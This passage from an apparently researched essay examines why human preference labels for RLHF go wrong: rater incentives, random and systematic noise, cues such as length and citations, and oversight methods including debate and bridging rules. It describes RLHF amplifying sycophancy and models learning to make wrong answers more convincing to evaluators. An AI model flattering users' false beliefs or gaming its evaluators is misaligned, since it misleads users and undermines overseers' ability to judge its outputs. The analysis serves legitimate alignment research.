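The method works only because raters treat their own reactions as evidence about other people's. Raters can reasonably do this for an unfamiliar question of taste, but they are much less likely to do it for a political dispute in which everybody already knows how opinion divides. A committed supporter of a higher minimum wage may know that only a quarter of raters share that view, and liking B will not change that estimate. Clicking A and clicking B then both pay exactly 1 point on average, so the rater has no financial reason to be honest on the kind of item where values are most likely to matter.

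A payment meant to encourage honest judgement can also reward raters for sharing a shortcut. If A and B are equally likely to be the popular choice across a set of items, any match pays 2 points. Raters who read carefully and split 75 to 25 on each item match 62.5% of the time and earn an average of 1.25 points per item. If they all choose the longer response without reading, they match every time and earn 2 points. Developers could reduce the problem by mixing in golden questions on which the longer response is clearly worse.

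Raters also have to understand what earns the reward. Madjiheurem, Sintsova and Pu (2016), in *Qualitative Framing of Financial Incentives*, doubted that crowd workers would follow the mathematics, so they tested plain descriptions. They cite earlier work, including a 2011 study by Shaw, Horton and Chen, in which bonuses tied to other workers' answers did best. In their own experiment, 1,135 MTurk workers chose the main emotion in each of 10 tweets from a list of 20 emotions, "no emotion" and "other". Everyone earned 50 cents and could qualify for a 10-cent bonus. Only the stated condition for the bonus varied, with versions such as showing "an additional effort", satisfying experts or agreeing with other workers.

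On easy tweets, the wording made no significant difference. On difficult ones, such as sarcastic remarks about rush hour, workers agreed most when they read that answers should "both agree with those of other workers and at the same time novel". They agreed least when the bonus depended on extra effort. A simple promise to reward agreement produced neither the most nor the least agreement, although it was the most direct request for what the researchers were measuring.

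Madjiheurem and colleagues treated the most common labels as correct, so a worker who guessed what others would say could score as well as one who understood the tweet. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the best wording made workers more perceptive. Every group could also earn a bonus, so it doesn't show whether any of the wordings was better than no bonus. With 22 options, workers probably had to read a tweet to predict what others would choose, whereas a rater comparing two chatbot responses can often guess the popular one from its length or confident tone.

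## What each kind of error does to a trained model

A rater who clicks at random and one who picks the longer response to save effort may be equally careless, but their labels affect a trained model differently. Random errors mostly weaken what a reward model learns, and a developer can compensate by collecting more labels. Errors that consistently favor one kind of response can change which response the reward model scores higher, however many labels the developer collects.

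### Random flips

Suppose attentive raters would choose response A over response B with probability P, and a random fraction e of the labels then come out reversed. The share of labels favouring A becomes

$$P' = (1-e)P + e(1-P) = e + (1-2e)P$$

If 80% of raters prefer response A and 20% of labels are flipped at random, A's share of the labels falls to 68%. A still has the majority, as it would at any flip rate below one half. A rater who guesses is right half the time, so guessing on 40% of items produces a flip rate of 20%.

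Random flips cost money because offsetting them takes more labels. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) gives an upper limit on how far flips can throw off a chat model trained by DPO, a method that uses no separate reward model. The limit is proportional to 1/(1 − 2e), where e is the flip rate, and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels. To keep the limit the same as it would be with no flips, a developer would need about 2.8 times as many labels at a flip rate of 20%, and 25 times as many at 40%.

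They also changed the training formula to cancel the flips. Ordinary DPO gives each label a loss L, which falls as the model comes to favour the preferred response over the rejected one. The corrected loss is

$$\hat{L} = \frac{(1-e)\,L(\text{label as recorded}) - e\,L(\text{label reversed})}{1-2e}$$

At a flip rate of 20%, the corrected loss is 1.33 times the loss for the recorded label minus 0.33 times the loss for its reverse. If A is the true preference, 80% of the labels favour A and 20% favour B. When the corrected loss is averaged over those labels, the terms for B cancel, leaving the loss that a clean label for A would give.

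The correction assumes that every label has the same chance of being reversed, and that this chance is below one half and known to the developer. In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning the rate on held-out data. Their version performed better than ordinary DPO when noise was high, but they added the noise artificially, so the tests do not show how well it handles raters' own mistakes.

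The formula also treats a sincere minority view the same way as a flipped label. In the minimum wage example, 73 raters chose the neutral response and 27 chose the one that argued for an increase. With e set to 0.2, the corrected loss trains the model as if the split were 88 to 12. If all 27 had sincerely preferred the response they chose, the correction would have cut a real minority's share by more than half.

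### Reversing labels on purpose

Wu, who secretly swapped raters' choices in the choice-blindness study, also tested how reward models respond to corrupted labels. Wu reversed a chosen share of the labels in 160,800 of Anthropic's early comparisons and trained two models on them, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma (two billion).

Wu measured the reward margin, the average gap between the scores of the preferred and the rejected response on held-out pairs. For DeBERTa, the margin fell by half when 16.3% of the labels were wrong, and for Gemma when 32.6% were. Accuracy, the share of held-out pairs on which the preferred response scores higher, changed little. For DeBERTa, it dropped by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%.

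Random flips should produce roughly what Wu reports, a much smaller margin with nearly the same accuracy. According to the flip formula, a flip rate of 22% halves the gap in scores on a pair that raters would split 80 to 20, without changing the winner. Wu presents the result as damage that standard checks miss, but the formula supports a less alarming interpretation, at least of the margin.

The damage was clearer when Wu used the models to choose responses. For each of 200 prompts, Wu had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 candidates, then scored the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. The benefit of choosing shrank as corruption increased and disappeared at 50%, where the labels no longer contain any information. The corrupted models' own scores kept rising with the number of candidates, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the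 responses were improving.

Models trained on noisier labels also relied more on response length. The correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed. With half the labels reversed, the models still ranked responses partly by length. They could not have learned this from those labels, so the preference probably came from the base model or the training process. Random errors by raters can therefore leave a reward model with a systematic bias that did not come from the raters.

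In a further test, Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest or smallest score gaps, instead of a random 30%. The table gives the share of held-out pairs on which DeBERTa then chose differently from the model trained on the original labels.

| Labels reversed | Pairs on which the model's choice changed |
|---|---|
| 10%, at random | 11% |
| 30%, at random | 20% |
| The 30% with the largest gaps | 23% |
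| The 30% with the smallest gaps | 40% |
| 50%, at random | 44% |

In Wu's experiment, reversing every label on the closest pairs did almost as much harm as making half of all labels wrong. The experiment is a better model of raters who all misjudge the same subtle differences than of hurried raters. Hurried raters are most likely to make mistakes on close pairs, but a rater who guesses on them gets half of them right. Guessing on the closest 30% would reverse only 15% of the labels, in no consistent direction.

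### What published noise rates measure

A developer needs a flip rate to use the corrected loss, and published estimates vary widely. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* that 39% of the labels were noisy in Anthropic's dataset, 3.6% in HelpSteer, an earlier NVIDIA dataset, and 48% in a third dataset, SHP.

These rates come from Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that a trained model's predictions contradict. The person who gave a flagged label may have clicked carelessly, but may also have had unusual tastes or noticed something that the model's predictions didn't reflect.

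Pan and colleagues list 321,600 items for Anthropic's dataset, exactly twice the 160,800 comparisons that Wu used. They train models to score one response at a time, so they probably split each comparison into one "good" response and one "bad" one. A mediocre response could then be labeled "good" when paired with a terrible one and "bad" when paired with an excellent one. Both labels would be right as comparisons, but they would contradict each other in training data that shows each response alone.

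Wu's results make it unlikely that 39% of the comparisons are random reversals. If they were, no model could match more than about 61% of the held-out labels, but DeBERTa matched about 67% after training on the original labels. Errors that follow a pattern could still be that common, because a model can learn to reproduce them. Wu puts the dataset's noise at 10% to 15%, citing 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its raters. If random reversals on both sides caused all of that disagreement, the noise rate would be about 25%.

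The choice matters in training because, with e set to 0.39, the corrected loss would treat a 60 to 40 split among raters as a 95 to 5 split.

### A bonus that points one way

Suppose that A is better than B by 1.0 on the Bradley-Terry scale, but B is 300 words longer, and raters add 0.4 points for every extra hundred words regardless of what they say. B gains 1.2 points for length, so it leads by 0.2 and wins 55% of the labels, whereas A would have won 73% if raters had judged only quality.

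Collecting more labels would not help, and the corrected loss would make matters worse. With e at 0.2, it would raise B's share from 55% to 58%, because it assumes that the majority is right and that noise has reduced its margin.

A shortcut can also reverse the result when only some raters use it. If careful raters choose A 73% of the time and hurried raters always choose B because it is longer, A loses its majority once about 32% of raters are hurried. If that 32% guessed at random, A would still get 66% of the labels.

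### The cues that raters reward

The most recent evidence on such bonuses comes from large public voting sites. On Compar:IA, a French government site, users compare responses from two anonymous models. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 127,092 of these votes, accounting for which models wrote the responses and for several features at once. A response one standard deviation longer than its rival had 8.3% higher odds of winning, and a response with one standard deviation more bold text had 11.0% higher odds. If the two responses were otherwise equal, the longer one would win about 52% of the time, and the one with more bold text about 53%.

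These are small effects, and Zilinskas and colleagues caution that a longer answer may also be more complete. Varied vocabulary had a larger association, at 16.8%. Unlike bold text, vocabulary can't be noticed at a glance, so many voters probably read at least part of the responses. Even so, adjusting for all the features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking. The adjusted ranking did not match outside tests of ability any better, so the researchers could not tell how much of the adjustment removed bias and how much removed real quality.

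An older experiment, *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023), separated length from quality by controlling both. GPT-4 answered 40 general questions, with planted errors in some answers, such as advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day to cope with stress. Crowd workers rated correct answers of about 50 words at 970 on the Elo scale used in chess, and answers of about 100 words with several major factual errors at 1025. This means they would prefer the long, wrong answer to the short, correct one about 58% of the time. Experts rated the long, wrong answers at 892 and the short, correct ones at 1029, so they would prefer the correct answer about 69% of the time.

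The crowd workers had to wait 20 seconds before they could submit a choice. Reading a 100-word answer and a 50-word one takes nearly 40 seconds at 240 words a minute, so workers could still choose before they had finished reading. But the experts all had at least a master's degree, so the difference between the two groups could be due to knowledge, care or both.

Citations can also work as a cue. *Search Arena* (2025), which studied chatbots that search the web, found that users favoured responses with more citations, and that irrelevant citations helped almost as much as relevant ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). But in two other collections of human judgements, *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people preferred fewer but more varied citations, and marked responses down when the citations in the text did not match the reference list. Both findings could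 be true of the same people, because a reader can spot a missing reference on the page but usually has to open a source to find out that it is irrelevant.

Flattery is the cue whose effect can be judged most clearly against the facts. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of existing preference data. In that analysis, Sharma and colleagues accounted for truthfulness and other qualities and found that raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs.

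### Whether haste explains the shortcuts

None of this shows that the raters were in a hurry, since a careful person may also find bold text easier to follow, value a thorough answer or want to reassure an anxious user. To show that haste is the cause, researchers would have to compare hurried and careful raters on the same pairs and find that the hurried ones rely more on the cue. No published study seems to have done this for preference labels, though several come close.

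de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded how people read. They blurred the text of 1,000 pairs from Anthropic's data, and 300 Prolific workers revealed it by moving the mouse over it. Each pair had three raters. The workers tended to skip the later parts of responses, although the instructions told them to read both carefully. A rater who does this can see that a response is long without noticing a mistake near the end. Comparing how often raters who skipped a lot and raters who skipped little chose the longer response would connect the cue to haste directly.

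The recordings also show why time alone is a poor measure of care. Raters who reread a response agreed with other raters more often, but those who took a long time agreed less often. De Langis and colleagues suggest that long reading times reflect uncertainty.

In Compar:IA, the association between bold text and winning was much weaker when users had exchanged several messages with the models before voting, while the association between vocabulary and winning hardly changed. This is indirect evidence that more engaged users may rely less on appearance. But users chose whether to continue, and those who did may not have read more carefully.

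Experiments on other tasks suggest that time affects how well people judge. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people with enough time evaluated relevance and trustworthiness better than people with too little. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of research on labelling, reports that strict time limits reduce performance and that long sessions without breaks make answers more variable. This added variability is more like random error than like the error that comes from raters taking the same shortcut.

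Slow raters can be biased too. In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2020), some people saw an anchor, a reference value that can pull later ratings towards it. Among those who took longer than average, the mean rating was 72 with the anchor and 40 without it. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that people who spent more time checking AI suggestions also changed more suggestions that were already right.

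Speed and agreement can also be unrelated. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators cut their typical time per tweet from about 20 seconds to under nine, but they worked at nearly the same speed on tweets they agreed about and tweets they disagreed about. They also gave the same label in increasingly long runs. These runs could reflect a developing habit or the order of the tweets. A habit that all three shared would not have lowered their agreement.

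Raters may share temporary conditions other than haste. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that stressful working conditions could shift many raters' preferences in the same direction, which averaging would not correct. They have no measurements yet.

### When some differences are harder to see

Inattention can distort a ranking even if raters have no favourite cue. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds that a rater picks one response over another, which under Bradley-Terry would equal the gap in their scores, as

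$$\ell = \eta + \beta\Delta$$

Here Δ is the difference in quality that the rater would see after full consideration, β is how much attention the rater gives that pair, and η is any influence unrelated to quality, such as position or format. Xing assumes, but does not measure, that length, fluency and a confident tone are among the features that take little effort to check.

A pair can be hard to label because the responses are nearly equal, or because the difference is large but easy to miss. The better response wins 55% of the labels if Δ is 0.2 and β is 1, and also if Δ is 2 and β is 0.1. A reward model will learn a gap of 0.2 in both cases, although in the second the worse response might contain a dangerous mistake in its fourth paragraph.

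When β is the same for every pair, all the gaps shrink by the same factor and the ranking survives, much as it does with random flips. When β varies, the ranking can fail. Xing gives an example with three responses whose true qualities are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. Raters notice B's advantage over C easily but mostly miss what makes A better than either. At one of the scales Xing considers, the numbers work out as follows:

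| Pair | True gap | β | Raters choosing the better response | Share predicted by the fitted Bradley-Terry scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

The majority is right about every pair, but the fitted scores are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, which puts B first. B's easy wins over C raise its score more than its narrow losses to A lower it. More labels would not help, because the percentages in the fourth column are already exact. A developer who counted the majority on each pair would get the order right. The example needs attention to differ tenfold between pairs, so it shows only that such a reversal is possible.

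Even when inattention leaves the ranking of responses unchanged, it increases the number of labels needed to find out which response is better. Xing shows that this number grows with 1/β², where β is the raters' level of attention, so halving their attention quadruples the number of labels needed.

Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in votes from Chatbot Arena, another public site for comparing models. If one scale explained all the votes, the results for models 1 and 2 and for models 2 and 3 would determine the result for models 1 and 3. In 15,001 votes, 4.2% of the variation did not fit any single scale, compared with the 2.5% expected from chance (p = 0.008). When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the evidence weakened to p = 0.06. As Xing acknowledges, mixing different prompts and voters can produce the same pattern. Voters who read everything but want different things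 could therefore also explain it.

Xing suggests that response times could help separate close pairs from hidden differences. The evidence is a perception experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Their choices contained almost no information about how much closer one bar was, but their response times contained some. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

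Those participants could see everything relevant at once. A rater who compares two long responses may be quick either because the difference is obvious or because they skipped the hard part and missed it. *ResponseRank*, which uses response times to estimate how strongly raters prefer a response, compares times only within one rater's work and among texts of similar length. Length and time were strongly correlated in its data, so controlling for length also removed part of what the times could predict.

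### How optimisation enlarges a shared error

A shared bias in the labels may be mild, but training a chat model against the resulting rewards can make it much stronger. Shapira and colleagues work this out for sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. In the idealised version of RLHF that they study, training changes the probability of each response y to a prompt x according to

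$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{k\,r(x,y)}$$

where r is the reward and k is how hard the developer optimises. Suppose every response that agrees with the user scores 0.5 more than every response that corrects the mistake. That gap corresponds to raters choosing agreement 62% of the time. If the base model agrees with the false belief in 20% of its responses, the trained model does so in 29% at k = 1, 65% at k = 4 and 93% at k = 8.

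Random flips would shrink a gap in score between two responses but would not create one on average. With few labels, chance can still give a bad response too high a score, and optimisation will then favour that response. Collecting more labels reduces this problem, but it does not reduce a bias that most raters share.

Whether training makes a model more or less sycophantic depends on how strongly raters prefer agreement, as well as how often. Under Bradley-Terry, the average log-odds over all pairs of an agreeing and a correcting response determines the direction. Suppose raters favour agreement by 55 to 45 on nine pairs out of ten, but favour the correction by 99 to 1 on the tenth. The average then favours correction, and mild optimisation makes the model less sycophantic.

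To see how often reward models score agreement above correction, Shapira and colleagues added false hints such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure" to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the hint and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. When they picked the highest-scoring response from a larger number of candidates, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the rest.

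These tests show that optimisation follows the tilt in the rewards, but not that raters caused it. A reward model can also inherit values from its base model, as the comparison of reward models built on Llama and Gemma showed. Where raters are responsible, Shapira and colleagues suggest that they may choose the response that seems kinder to the user or may share the user's false belief. A careful rater could do either, so a shared error does not necessarily come from haste.

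They proposed subtracting a penalty from the reward of any response that endorses a false belief. Unlike the corrected DPO loss, this penalty requires the developer to know which way the raters lean and to detect agreement reliably. They proved that the penalty changes the trained model as little as possible, but did not test it in full training.

Optimisation can also make errors harder to catch. Researchers reported in 2024 that RLHF made language models' wrong answers more convincing to people evaluating them under time limits.

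## What each answer implies for designing oversight

A developer who attributes bad labels to careless raters will spend money on giving them more time, checking their work and paying bonuses. If the cause is instead the raters' values, the developer has to decide whose values the model should follow, which checking can't settle. If raters have no settled view, the developer needs to change the question or the answers they can choose from.

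### Paying for attention

The cheapest way to reduce inattention is to change the task. Kraus and Kroll advise developers to keep labelling tasks short or split long ones into small parts, and to give raters practice rounds first. Paying by the hour instead of by the item removes the incentive to rush, but it can also encourage raters to work too slowly.

Collecting more labels per item also helps against random guessing, but a labeling budget is often better spent on careful labels, because halving raters' attention roughly quadruples the number of labels needed for the same accuracy.

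Developers who want to pay raters for careful work need a way to measure it. Liu and colleagues have raters label some items twice and check whether the labels match. They compare two contracts based on the results. Under an all-or-nothing contract, the rater receives a base salary, plus a bonus if enough of the repeated items get matching labels. Under a linear contract, pay rises steadily with the share that match.

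Each contract leaves the company worse off than if it could observe effort directly. The loss arises because raters dislike gambling with their income. When pay depends on a small sample of repeats, a careful rater can still lose money through bad luck, and the company has to pay extra to make the job worth taking. Larger samples leave less to luck. For large n, the two losses shrink in proportion to

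$$\text{linear: } \frac{1}{I\,n} \qquad\qquad \text{all-or-nothing: } \frac{1}{\sqrt{I\,n\log n}}$$

where I measures how much each repeated item reveals about the rater's effort. Going from 10 repeats to 100 cuts the loss tenfold under linear pay but only about 4.5-fold under an all-or-nothing bonus, because raters ease off once they are fairly sure of passing. Linear pay rewards one more match equally at any level, and Liu and colleagues prove that no contract can make the loss shrink faster than 1/n. If raters cared only about their average pay, a suitable linear contract would have no loss at all, however few items the company repeated.

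The value of I depends on the kind of check. If a rater passes each check with probability (1 + ca)/2, then

$$I = \frac{c^2}{1-c^2a^2}$$

Suppose raters are careful on 80% of items and, when careful, almost always give the same answer to a repeated item, so c is 0.98 for a repeat. If careful raters split 75 to 25 and an expert always takes the majority side, c is only 0.5 for a comparison with the expert. One repeated item then provides about as much information as eight expert checks. A golden question that every careful rater answers correctly has a c of 1, so it is as informative as a repeat.

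These results apply to large samples, so they don't show which contract is better with 20 checks. Liu and colleagues illustrated them with simulations, not paid raters. Paying for consistency also rewards fixed habits, so a developer would need to combine repeated questions with golden questions that expose those habits.

### When an AI assistant is nearly always right

Many labelling platforms now show raters an AI system's suggested answer and ask them to check it. If the suggestions are right 95% of the time, a rater who accepts them all is also right 95% of the time, and careful reading can add at most five percentage points. Suppose careful reading catches every mistake and takes effort that the rater values at 20 cents an item. A developer who pays only for correct answers then has to offer $4 an item before reading is worthwhile, because reading earns the rater extra money only on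 the one item in 20 where the suggestion is wrong. If the suggestions are right 99% of the time, the developer has to offer $20.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that the problem affects every payment scheme based on accuracy alone, including golden questions, random spot checks and agreement with other raters. If raters care only about average pay and the scheme is linear, the cost of keeping them attentive grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the assistant's error rate. More elaborate schemes might slow the growth, but the cost still rises without limit as p approaches zero. The proof assumes pay can't fall below zero. Heavy fines for mistakes could avoid the problem, but few people would accept a job on those terms.

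Their solution is for the developer to plant errors in the assistant's suggestions on a small random share of items and pay a bonus to raters who correct them. If one item in ten is planted and the bonus is $2, careful reading earns a rater an average of 20 cents an item, however accurate the assistant is. The bonuses then cost the developer an average of 20 cents an item instead of $4. The developer can also use real past mistakes by the assistant that people have already corrected, which are harder for raters to recognise as tests.

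Ordinary golden questions can fail badly at catching raters who copy an AI assistant's answers. The correct answers are close to certain, so the assistant would probably get nearly all of them right and the rater would pass. A useful test item has an answer that is clear to a careful person but that the assistant gets wrong, and such items become rarer as assistants improve.

Yin and colleagues estimated that their method could cut the budget needed for a given level of precision by 70% to 80%, but they assumed rather than observed how raters' effort would respond to pay. The method also requires a correct answer, so the developer has no error to plant if two responses are both accurate and differ only in tone. The developer cannot plant errors in the answers of a chatbot that a rater has opened in another window, either.

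### Written standards

When raters disagree about values, a developer can ask them to apply a rule instead of their own preferences, since extra care and averaging won't resolve the disagreement. In the minimum wage example, a rule against taking sides lets the dissenting rater choose the neutral response without changing his mind, because he only has to recognise which response takes a side.

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public standard of this kind, though OpenAI wrote it for models, not raters. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) announced a version built around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The revision dropped much of the detailed style guidance, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A developer could ask raters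 which of two responses better follows such a document.

People read the same document differently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, points out that the five values often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little help with hard cases. Under one passage, the model should consider how users might respond to relevant information or a chance to think, but should not treat its guess about their eventual decision as a decision they have made. Two careful raters could easily disagree about what a user would decide on reflection, and so choose different responses.

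*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) cites a study in which different interpreters of the same written principles agreed only 73% of the time. Many projects do at least as well without written principles. However, that study's researchers had reconstructed the principles from preference data, and rules written to guide labeling might be clearer.

More detailed definitions can make labels more consistent, at least when AI models do the labelling. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), detailed definitions of each category, combined with panels of language models, reduced disagreement between models by up to 57 times. Most of the remaining disagreements came from ambiguous cases where more than one provision applied, which the document's writers could settle with specific rulings. Human raters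 did worse with the same document because they fell back on intuition. A long rulebook may therefore suit an AI judge better than a person, and a short statement of values leaves human raters plenty of room to follow their own values.

Even if everyone applied a standard the same way, it would still reflect the values of the people who wrote it. Writing those values down at least lets outsiders see and dispute them, which is much harder when they are spread over thousands of individual labels.

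### Panels and separate models

A developer can also ask the public what the standard should be. In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave. It found that they largely agreed with its Model Spec and made changes in response to some of the disagreements. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), a project that included Anthropic researchers, went further by taking the principles themselves from the public and training a model on them.

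A representative panel can still overrule a minority, and it may be too small to measure what the minority thinks. In OpenAI's CoVal dataset, about 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked responses and proposed their own criteria for a good one. On a yes-or-no question, a random sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about three percentage points. If participants were spread evenly across the countries, each country would have about 53, with a margin of about 14 points. A panel this size can measure overall opinion but would detect only large differences between countries. OpenAI presents CoVal as a way to show trade-offs between values, not as a source of single correct answers. That is a sensible use, but whoever trains the model still has to decide which values to favor.

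Training a separate model for each group would avoid that choice, but each model would have less data. With ten equal groups, each model would get a tenth of the labels, and the random error in its estimates would be about three times as large. Separate models also help only if the groups have different preferences, and in most studies, demographics and party affiliation predicted little of the variation between raters. Grouping people by their attitudes to the issue at hand would probably work better. Even then, the developer needs a default for users whose group is unknown, and a factual question shouldn't have a different answer for each group.

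### Approval from both sides

Instead of choosing between groups, a developer can require that a response satisfy people who usually disagree. The social network X uses a rule like this for Community Notes, which are short corrections that users write for misleading posts. Other users rate each note, and the software models their ratings roughly as

$$\text{rating} = \text{baseline} + \text{rater's leniency} + \text{note's helpfulness} + (\text{rater's leaning} \times \text{note's leaning})$$

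The last term accounts for the approval a note gets for suiting one side. X publishes a note only if its helpfulness term is high enough. A note that left-leaning raters love and right-leaning raters reject usually won't be published, even if most of the raters are left-leaning.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, provide recent data on how the rule works. Between November 2025 and January 2026, their AI system wrote 1,614 notes for X. They compared these with 1,332 notes that people had written about the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters. The averages below come from their regression, where 0 is "not helpful" and 1 is "helpful":

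| Raters | Notes written by people | Notes written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Neutral | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Right-leaning | 0.73 | 0.74 |

The AI notes did at least as well with every group, but they appealed much more to left-leaning and neutral raters than to right-leaning ones. The gap between left-leaning and right-leaning raters grew from 0.03 to 0.11. Ratings can therefore rise in every group even as the gap between groups widens.

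Despite these high averages, X approved only 18% of the human notes and 13% of the AI notes. It rated 4% of the human notes and 1% of the AI notes "not helpful" and left the rest undecided. One reason is that the software pulls scores towards zero when a note has few ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, notes had about eight ratings each and only about 2% passed. A developer with four labels per pair who copied the rule unchanged would approve almost nothing.

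Leaving most items undecided is less of a problem in training than on a social network, because the developer can drop undecided pairs or write a response that both sides accept. But dropping them removes guidance on the most disputed subjects, where the model may need it most. The rule corrects only for the main divide in the ratings, so it does little for a religious minority whose members belong to both political camps. It also does not filter out shortcuts that both sides share, such as favouring long responses.

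### Debate before judges with opposed beliefs

Some disagreements that look like clashes of values are partly about facts. One proposed method for settling the factual part is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer, which is right half the time.

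In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Before and after three rounds of argument, participants judged whether specific claims were true. They could question the AI systems, which had access to relevant sources.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study with 507 people. The researchers chose scientific topics that few people know well, such as mirror life, and arranged for about half the judges in each condition to start with a false general belief about the topic. Each person saw only one session.

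| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream | 64.2% to 71.1% | 63.4% to 55.9% |
| Rahman and colleagues, sceptical | 62.0% to 69.0% | 59.3% to 64.3% |
| Carro and colleagues, all | 41.3% to 57.6% | 51.3% to 48.8% |

In the COVID-19 study, debate raised the accuracy of both mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven points. Rahman and colleagues also report that final accuracy was higher with debate than with a single adviser, by 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics, though the difference among sceptics could be chance. Much of the difference among mainstream judges came from the harm done by bad advisers. When an adviser argued for the wrong answer to a mainstream judge who had started out right, only 39.5% of the final answers were correct.

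The groups also disagreed less on the specific claims than their general beliefs suggest, since their starting accuracy differed by only two points. The study shows that debate can help people with either outlook, but it doesn't show that debate can close a large gap between them.

Carro and colleagues found a larger gain, but their debate group started out less accurate than coin-flipping and ten points below the adviser group, so it had more room to improve. The percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, which are small enough that the nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily be chance, although the improvement within the debate group was statistically significant. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, gave the best result, with accuracy rising from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

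Neither experiment compared debate with a neutral summary of the evidence on both sides, so any benefit may have come from hearing both sides rather than from the AI systems arguing with each other.

Debate also can't settle a disagreement about what matters. In the minimum wage example, it could correct a rater's beliefs about how past increases affected employment, but not how the rater weighs wages against jobs. Debate is expensive, too. The COVID-19 sessions took about 11 minutes each, which costs $2.75 at $15 an hour, while AlpacaFarm's comparisons cost $0.25 each. Developers could reserve debate for disputed factual claims and give more weight to confident judges. In the pooled results of Carro and colleagues, judgements made with at least 75% confidence were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judgements.

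### When raters have no settled view

A rater who has no preference can say so if the form offers a "no preference" button. The developer can then count the label as half a vote for each response, which pulls the two responses' scores closer together. Forced guesses have the same effect on average, but when each pair has only one label, every guess enters the data as a definite choice. Golden questions with a clear winner would help reveal hurried raters who use the button to avoid reading.

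Clearer instructions may also reduce disagreement. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) distinguishes ambiguous texts from instructions that fail to cover a case, and clearer instructions fix only the second problem. The annotation project in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used about 50 trial items to find gaps in its guidelines before five people labelled each real item. All five gave different labels only about 1% of the time, which the paper takes as a sign that the guidelines were clear. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of possible labels, since with five equally likely labels, random answers would all differ only about 4% of the time.

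Kraus and Kroll warn that guidelines with rigid definitions of vague concepts can stop raters from using their ordinary understanding. For preference labels, it probably makes sense to state whether accuracy outranks brevity, but not to define "helpful" at length.

Asking people to discuss the item is less promising on current evidence. After some of the debates, Carro and colleagues had groups of judges talk for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Those questions had correct answers, though, and discussion might help people more when they are working out what they want. It might also lead quieter members to adopt the view of whoever speaks most confidently. A developer could distinguish these two effects by asking each person again privately a week later.

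### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Developers who mistake disagreement for carelessness may remove careful raters instead of careless ones. Suppose 80% of careful raters belong to one camp and 20% to another, and the camps choose opposite responses on every contested item. On those items, a rater in the majority agrees with about 80% of the others, a rater in the minority agrees with about 20%, and someone who guesses agrees with about half. A developer who removes the raters with the lowest agreement will remove the whole minority before removing anyone who guesses.

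The same filter works well when fewer items are contested. If a tenth are contested and careful raters agree on the rest, a minority rater agrees with the others 92% of the time, far more often than a guesser does. Minority raters agree with the others less often than guessers do only when more than 62.5% of the items are contested. A general dataset is unlikely to reach that share, but a collection of political or safety prompts might.

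Developers can also make the opposite mistake and treat every disagreement as a difference in values. Suppose all raters would prefer the safer of two answers about smuggling weapons, but they guess on 40% of items. A fifth of the labels will then favour the dangerous answer. A developer who preserves that split to reflect diverse views will train the model to represent a view that none of the raters hold.

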